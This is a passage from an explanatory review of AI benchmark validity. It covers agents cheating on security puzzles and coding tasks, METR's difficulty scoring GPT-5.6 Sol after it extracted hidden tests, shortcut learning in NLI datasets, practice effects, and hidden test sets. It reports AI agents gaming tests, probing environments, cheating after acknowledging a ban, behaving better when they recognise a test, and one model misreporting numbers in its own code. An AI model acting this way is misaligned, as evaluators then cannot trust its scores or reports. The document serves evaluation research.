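This produced 1,518 records of everything the agents did. A language model read each record for signs of cheating, and a program scanned it for suspicious commands and search terms. The language model then reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved. The researchers excluded 23 records because one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles under the standard instruction.

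| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | Pass rate | Solved fairly | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

At baseline, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no puzzles at baseline and did not cheat under any instruction, so the paper's title is a slight exaggeration.

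Forbidding cheating reduced it, but eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating under the severe instruction. Attempts involving improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, while attempts involving probes of the test environment rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that had not probed the environment at baseline now did so. In eight cases across the two stricter conditions, the model's written reasoning mentioned the ban before the model broke it.

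The gap between the baseline pass rate of 41.5% and the 26.1% solved fairly probably exaggerates how much cheating inflated the models' apparent skill, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles at baseline but only two fairly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation. When it was told not to cheat, it solved nine fairly. Across all 22 models, the share solved fairly under the severe instruction was 34.4%, which suggests that the baseline pass rate was about 7 percentage points too high rather than 15.

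Cheating can also change how models rank, whereas rankings held up well when researchers reused test sets for image classifiers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 puzzles at baseline, but they solved 15, 11 and 8 fairly. Under the standard instruction, Opus 4.8 solved 20 fairly, more than either of the others. The researchers ran each combination only once and estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. Even so, a buyer who saw only the baseline pass counts would not have known that the models differed in how many puzzles they solved fairly.

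### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits of Cybench had suggested that cheating was rare. Hamin and Edelman found that agents had passed by cheating in 0.3% of NIST's records. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an April 2026 study called Meerkat, which found cheating in 16 of 464 passes, or 3.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. NIST's is a share of all attempts, and the comparable figure for Dreadnode's baseline is 15.4% (78 of 506), about fifty times as high. Meerkat's is a share of passes, and Dreadnode's comparable figure is 37.1%, about eleven times as high.

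Part of the difference comes from what the auditors counted. Dreadnode flagged any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent found nothing useful, whereas Meerkat looked for solutions that agents had obtained. NIST describes its figures as lower bounds. Dreadnode also gave its agents web access and, at baseline, did not forbid them from using it to find solutions, while other evaluators' default instructions may have suppressed some cheating. Dreadnode's results support this explanation. Under the severe instruction, agents passed by cheating in only 2.2% of attempts, and these made up 5.9% of passes, which is not far from Meerkat's figure.

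The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports rates between these extremes. Its security tests have rules about what is in scope, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Dreadnode recorded GPT-5.4 cheating in 56.5% of attempts at baseline and 8.7% under the severe instruction. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on its tools, tasks and instructions, so a rate from one test cannot be applied to another.

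It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which they generally did, but neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relationship. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating sometimes leaves an evaluator without a usable score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths.

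GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it used interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
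| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. A handful of tasks can have this much influence because, as The Decoder notes, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent cheats on the longest tasks and those attempts count as successes, METR has few failures from which to estimate the limit of the agent's ability. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have done the tasks without cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, where it needed data most.

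METR judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best models of its day, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

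### Lower rates in the newest models

Some recent models cheat much less. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

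Faisal also reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but far too narrow to explain differences of that size. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

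Later models also had lower rates than earlier ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5's rate was 14.1%, more than three times that of Opus 5.5, and all the Gemini 4 models were below 20%. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour, at least on tests of this kind.

A small experiment suggests that part of the improvement may depend on whether a model recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

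Concealed cheating is worse for a benchmark than a model behaving well only when it recognises a test. Such a model would worry its users, but its test scores could still be valid, since it did not cheat to get them. peralice looked more closely at some runs that had seemed honest and found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers used in its own code. METR had warned in June that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to evade detection.

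### What test designers can do

Newly written tasks protect against only one of NIST's two kinds of cheating. An agent can't look up a solution that nobody has published, but it can exploit a flaw in the scoring software as easily on new tasks as on old ones. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks. They audited ten prominent benchmarks and, according to a summary by Kouremetis and colleagues, could get near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task.

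Wang and colleagues therefore want designers to treat a benchmark as a system that must withstand attack. For security puzzles, Kouremetis and colleagues recommend cutting off internet access, isolating the agent from the scoring software and using unreleased tasks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* experiments, a better-protected environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. But some tasks need web access, and designers can't be sure they have found every flaw, so evaluators also have to inspect what agents did.

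Hidden extra tests may not catch much of the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect it in programming tasks and found that a language model acting as judge caught clear cases very well, while hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But Dreadnode's judge overlooked evidence in records of more than 100 messages, so the company added the program and the human reviewer. Asking the agent is also unreliable. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI reviews the records behind its published scores by hand, which is slower.

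Evaluators who test teams of agents have a further reason to keep cheats out of shared records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, though they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Marking a cheated solution as a failure therefore does not protect the rest of the test if other agents can still read that solution.

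After the audit, the evaluator should report the score both with and without suspect passes, along with the rules and tools the agents had. Dreadnode's baseline result would read "41.5% passed, 26.1% without signs of cheating". Discarding all attempts with cheating gives 132 passes in 339 attempts, or 38.9%, but this assumes that agents cheated on puzzles no harder than the rest. When these figures are far apart, the evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, which gives a better estimate than any adjustment to the old results.

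Developers decide what to report, and few report checking their results for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four had evaluated their models' security skills, but none of them reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had called the security benchmark Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic removed cheated runs from the programming scores but not from the security scores.

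## Why a fixed train-test split rewards specialisation

A system can score well on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, even if the organiser keeps the test set secret, uses it only once and catches every cheat. The builders of a fixed train-test split take the training and test items from the same source, so any quirk of that source appears in both. A system that learns the quirk in training can use it again on the test.

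A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer without the skill the benchmark should test. A system that uses a shortcut would score high across the whole population the test items are drawn from, so its high test score is not a statistical error. The score becomes misleading when the items come from somewhere else.

### Half of each question

The best-documented case is natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). For two large benchmarks of this kind, SNLI and MultiNLI, each online worker read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

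In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to judge how two sentences relate, but showed it only one of them, the hypothesis. A system like this, which sees too little of each item to solve it properly, is called a partial-input baseline. Because the relation depends on both sentences, the classifier should have done no better than a program that always gives the most common label.

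| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier succeeded because the workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a premise, they often used a word such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made the sentences longer. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

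Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence entailed by one about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Workers followed the same procedure for the training and test items, so a classifier that learned their habits from the training set could use them on the test set.

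The researchers then tested three strong models that read both sentences. They labelled a test item "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had got it right, and "hard" if not. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on shortcuts and that the field had overestimated its progress. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so these models must have learned something else. That may include subtler shortcuts.

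Deleting the easy items (known as adversarial filtering) does not reliably solve the problem. If the builders removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue to the other two classes.

Much larger language models can also answer from partial input. In 2024, Nishant Balepur and co-authors gave four of them the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer, in one case by 33 points. A capable model can sometimes infer the question from the options, so some of this may be intelligent guessing, which is a real skill but not the one a knowledge test is meant to measure.

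### Sentences built to break the shortcut

A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists. To find out whether a model relies on that shortcut, researchers need items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set, HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get the first pair right and the second wrong. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates, and covers three forms of this shortcut. The hypothesis may reuse the premise's words in any order, repeat an unbroken run of them, or repeat a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs of each form.

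McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a Google language model that scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were nearly perfect on the half of HANS where the shortcut works. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, BERT averaged about 16% for reused words, 4% for unbroken runs and 16% for grammatical units. The other models mostly scored below 10%. When the hypothesis just swapped the subject and object of the premise, BERT got every pair wrong.

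People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors followed a different pattern from the models' errors. Online workers scored 76%, with almost the same accuracy on both halves of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%.

The training data helps to explain why the ordinary test had missed the problem. In 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 are labelled entailment and 261 are not, so the shortcut is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain about seven counterexamples, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. The percentage loss would be no larger with a million test pairs.

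McCoy and colleagues largely repaired the fault by changing the training data. They added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the ordinary test hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. To test whether the models had learned more than the templates, the researchers repeated the experiment but left some sentence types out of the added pairs. BERT handled some of the missing types well. But when the only passive sentences added were ones whose hypotheses did not follow, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses did follow, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

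Later models relied less on this shortcut. Lifu Tu and co-authors reported in 2020 that larger models with more pretraining did considerably better on HANS after ordinary MultiNLI training, though still worse than on MultiNLI itself. They attributed the improvement to the models learning more from the few counterexamples in the training data.

### Familiar players and strangers

Training and test items may also come from the same group of people. In *Ampe-DB*, Biney and Aboah (2026) filmed Ampe, a Ghanaian game in which two players jump and each lands with one leg extended. They trained systems to recognise which of the four combinations of left and right legs a clip shows. One system used general features of the video image, and another used only the positions of the players' joints.

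The dataset has 637 clips of 15 players. Biney and Aboah split it in three ways and scored the systems by macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each class and averages the results over the four classes. A perfect system scores 1.

| Kept out of training | Video system | Joint-position system |
|---|---|---|
| The test clips only (fixed split) | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| The pairs of players in the test clips | 0.418 | 0.811 |
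| One player who appears in every test clip | 0.384 | 0.839 |

The two systems looked equally good on the fixed split, but with an unfamiliar player, the video system lost more than half of its score, while the other system kept most of its own. Duplicate clips do not explain the difference, because the researchers had found all the identical files and kept each set of copies on one side of the split.

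The video system may have learned to recognise the players. Two of the 15 appear in only one class, and several others in only some of the classes, so knowing who is in a clip narrows down the answer. Biney and Aboah did not test this explanation, and the system could also have used clothing or background. The study is also small, since only six players had clips in all four classes and could serve as the unfamiliar player, and the system's scores varied a good deal among them. Using joint positions does not fully solve the problem either. On the simpler task of deciding whether the players had extended the same leg or different legs, the joint-position system fell from 0.981 on the fixed split to 0.675 with an unfamiliar player.

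Some researchers would call the fixed split leaky. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, cites a survey in which having samples from the same source in both the training and test sets was among the most common kinds of leakage. Whether the fixed split is leaky depends on how the score will be used. It is the right test for a system that will only ever watch these 15 people, but a system that will be used on strangers needs the test with unfamiliar players.

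### Practising the format of a test

A language model can also specialise in the format of a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the benchmark tasks during training, even if the model never trains on the test items. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives trial models the best benchmark scores. The paper treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models.

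The boundary between specialisation and contamination is not sharp. A study of *soft contamination* examines whether near-duplicates of test items in the training data also help a model with other items of the same task.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, meaning models without the later fine-tuning that makes an assistant, on MMLU and the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers separated those trained before November 2023 from those trained after it, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so the researchers estimated the newer models' lead at equal computing power by fitting

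$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computing power used to pretrain it, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing once $\log C$ passes the threshold $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is how fast it then rises. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

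They then trained all 56 models on the same practice questions and repeated the comparison. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. As a further check, they took only older models, trained copies of some of them on the practice questions, and measured how much better the copies scored than the originals.

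| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone therefore produced a lead as large as that of the newer models. Once the models had practised equally, the leads that remained were too small to distinguish from chance.

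Contamination might also have given newer models an advantage, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Evaluators normally score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. In that format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in both formats.

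The reverse change, putting MMLU in the continuation format, shrank the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Their higher scores on the usual MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions, not from greater knowledge.

Practice also affected comparisons between developers. At equal computing power, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2. The Pythia models, from a research project that used little practice material, had done no better than guessing. After equal practice, scores rose with computing power in much the same way for all three families.

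Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend equal practice before any comparison. They draw an analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,000 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

The correction is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. Few people need a model that is good at picking from four listed options, so it makes sense to remove that advantage from a test of knowledge. But arithmetic is useful however a model learned it. Someone who needs a model to do arithmetic today gains little from knowing that another model could match it after training on 600,000 exercises. Comparing models at equal computing power also ignores that newer models tend to be smaller and so cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, roughly matched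 Llama 2 with 70 billion.

### Rankings after equal practice

If models differ mainly in which tests they have practised for, equal practice should make their rankings on different benchmarks more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 models, and ranked the models on each benchmark before and after this training.

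They measured the agreement between two rankings by Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{model pairs in the same order} - \text{model pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all model pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average tau over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the models had equal practice. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

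To check whether the fine-tuning itself created the new order, the researchers measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78, so the order reflects something the base models already had. For models already fine-tuned as assistants, the average tau was only 0.51.

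The agreement may be lower for the choices that buyers and developers face. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any fair test would rank the largest above the smallest. After equal practice, a single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models pretrained with more computing power scored higher on it. Much of the improved agreement may therefore reflect differences in model size.

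The method also needs a training set for each benchmark, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune the models, which some companies are reluctant to give. The researchers recommend using it alongside ordinary testing, which is still needed to find out what a model can do as released.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made a more general objection to fixed tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In outline, the argument runs:

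1. Skill at a task can come from knowledge that developers build in, from training data, or from the system's own capacity to deal with situations for which neither has prepared it.
2. If developers know the task in advance, they can supply enough built-in knowledge and data to reach almost any level of skill.
3. A system can therefore be highly skilled at a known task with little capacity to deal with new situations.
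4. So skill at a known task does not, by itself, show general ability.

Chess is the standard example. The programs that beat the world champion could only play chess, though people had expected a machine that could do so to be intelligent in other ways too.

Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in the full definition, the measure is an average over tasks of

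$$\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

where $GD$ is how much the task differs from what the system has been prepared for, $P$ is the relevant built-in knowledge and $E$ is the relevant experience. A system scores highly if it masters unfamiliar tasks from little knowledge and few examples. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general procedure can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real system.

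The argument is valid, but it shows only that skill at one known task does not prove general ability. Such skill may still be evidence of general ability, especially when one system does well on many tasks that its developers did not prepare for separately. The second premise also leaves out the resources required. Developers may be able to develop skill at any one task, but doing so separately for thousands of tasks could take more resources than building a system that learns well.

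### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new "before" grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting, symmetry and goals, which limits the advantage of built-in knowledge. To limit the advantage of practice, the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles hidden.

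For about five years, the scores were consistent with the argument. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well on many academic exams, solved about 5%. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind, in March 2025. Publicly available models at first scored in single digits, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The leading models scored below 1% at launch. That score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because launch scores on ARC-AGI-2 were out of date within a year.

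The results support Chollet's argument more than they support ARC as a measure of general ability. Once the format is public, solving ARC puzzles is a known task, and developers can train systems specifically for it. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model trained on many synthetic puzzles. Scores also dropped sharply from the first version of ARC to the second, as one would expect if some of the skill was specific to the first, although the new puzzles were harder for people too.

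Practice on similar puzzles is unlikely to fully explain the high ARC scores of Gemini 3 Deep Think and the o3 preview, because both were general-purpose models that also did well on mathematics and programming. Researchers would need to know how many similar puzzles each model had trained on to work out how much practice contributed, and companies rarely publish that. Without that information, no ARC result could refute the claim that every high score comes from practice.

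### Testing tasks and testing abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, an AI evaluation researcher, draws a related distinction between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. A task-oriented test measures how well a system does a particular job, such as translating contracts. An ability-oriented test tries to measure something that would explain performance on many jobs, as psychologists do when they test memory or spatial reasoning.

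The same test can measure a general ability in one test-taker and only a specialised skill in another. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two boards according to how many dots they have, a test researchers have used to study the sense of quantity in many kinds of animals and in people of different ages. If a monkey does well, a researcher can reasonably infer that it has some sense of quantity that it also uses elsewhere, because nobody designed the monkey for this test. A programmer can fairly easily write software that counts the dots without mistakes, but its perfect score doesn't support the same inference, because the software was written for this test.

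A language model is somewhere between the two. Its developers did not program it to answer MMLU, but they may have chosen its training data with MMLU in mind. To make a claim about an ability, an evaluator therefore needs a range of tasks that require it, preferably unlike the ones developers prepare for. The evaluator should also check that success falls as the tasks demand more of that ability. This is harder than running a benchmark, partly because researchers have no agreed list of AI systems' abilities, and abilities that occur together in people may not do so in software.

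### When a specialist is what the user wants

Many users do not need general ability. A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays does not need it to be able to learn unrelated tasks. If the test images come from the hospital's own patients and equipment, the population score is the right measure for the hospital, and a system that exploits stable features of that equipment may be the best choice.

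Specialised systems still compete well with general ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, time series and protein structures, and found no evidence that language models had generally replaced specialised models. In one of the studies, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. The review is only moderate evidence because one person selected the papers. It also found that language models were competitive on some problems, such as predictions from very few examples.

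Progress on a fixed benchmark has also often carried over to other tests. The rankings of image classifiers hardly changed when researchers replaced the ImageNet photographs, and the rankings study by Zhang and colleagues cites earlier work in which ImageNet rankings also held on other image benchmarks. A developer could therefore usually rely on ImageNet rank to choose a network for other image tasks. However, those networks, unlike language models, had mostly trained on the same data.

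The defence of specialisation holds only if the system is used where its test items came from. The hospital's test would poorly predict performance at another hospital with different scanners and patients, just as the fixed Ampe split poorly predicted performance on unfamiliar players. Developers who already have data from several hospitals can check for this by training on all but one hospital and testing on the one left out.

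## Hidden, newly written and generated tests

Leaving one hospital out of training works because the developers know exactly what their system trained on. Outsiders seldom know what a language model trained on, so benchmark organisers look for questions it cannot have seen in training. They can keep the questions secret, collect new ones after the model's training data ends, generate them by computer, or give every system new questions at the same time.

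### Hidden tests held by a third party

In May 2024 Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, launched the SEAL leaderboards. Experts write the questions, and Scale keeps them unpublished. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company promises datasets that "can't be gamed". The mathematics test was based on GSM1k, the new grade-school problems on which some models lost up to 8 points.

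Nobody can copy unpublished questions from the web, but Scale has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. By default, Scale therefore lists a model only if it has not tested any of that company's models on the same questions before. It may make an exception after a major launch, but it greys out the model's entry and adds a warning. The rule also prevents companies from using repeated scores to tune a model. However, each company gets only one clean result per set of questions, so Scale needs new questions to follow a company's progress.

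ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC puzzles, divides its hidden puzzles into a "semi-private" set, which it sends to companies' servers, and a "private" set, which it keeps for a Kaggle competition whose entries run without internet access. Under its testing policy, it requires companies to retain none of the puzzles and turns off web search, since a model could leak a puzzle in a search query. It still expects limited leakage over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

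ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can practise on the public puzzles, so a system fitted to them does worse on the semi-private ones. An approach that won an ARC competition in 2020 solved 39% of the public puzzles and 17% of the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. A later system by Ryan Greenblatt solved 42% and 43%, respectively. Part of the first gap arose because the public puzzles are easier. ARC Prize now accepts an outside entry only if its two scores are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

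A gap that narrows over the years may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, but the gap also narrows as systems improve, because neither score can pass 100%. A system trained on both sets might show no gap.

Keeping test puzzles hidden does little to stop developers from specialising in a benchmark. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that developers can now overfit to hidden puzzles if the public ones are similar enough. They noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while it worked on a puzzle. Those are ARC's standard colours, but the prompt used only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. That material could all have come from the public puzzles, so the colour references are not evidence that the hidden ones leaked. Chollet and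 colleagues cannot tell how much this training raised the model's score.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

A hidden test also depends on who holds it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, one of Epoch's contractors complained in January 2025 that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding either, and Epoch apologised.

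Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It could tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

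OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on the holdout set. The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement. But even without training on the problems, a developer with such access can choose the model version and settings that score best on them, while rivals without access have to guess which will score best.

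Suspicion grew later, when OpenAI reported a score of 32% for the smaller o3-mini and Epoch reported 11%. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* found the difference exasperating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power, and it tested on a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch's 290). The gap is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

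Epoch planned a holdout of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. With so few problems, chance alone can produce a gap of about 13 percentage points (at 95% confidence) between a model's scores on the holdout and on the other 250 problems, if the model can solve a quarter of them all. The holdout could expose a model that owed most of a 25% score to leaked solutions, but it would probably not reveal an advantage of 5 points.

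The holder of a test may also have an interest in the result. Bansal and Maini (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) point out that Scale AI sells training data to some of the companies it ranks, including OpenAI and Cohere. They argue that bias could arise even if everyone acted in good faith, because annotators may prefer answers like those they wrote for a customer's training data. They do not claim that Scale AI's rankings are biased.

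To simulate this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for two rival data companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers only 50.7% of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, the Claude-trained copy was 81 points ahead when Claude judged and 7 points behind when GPT-4o did.

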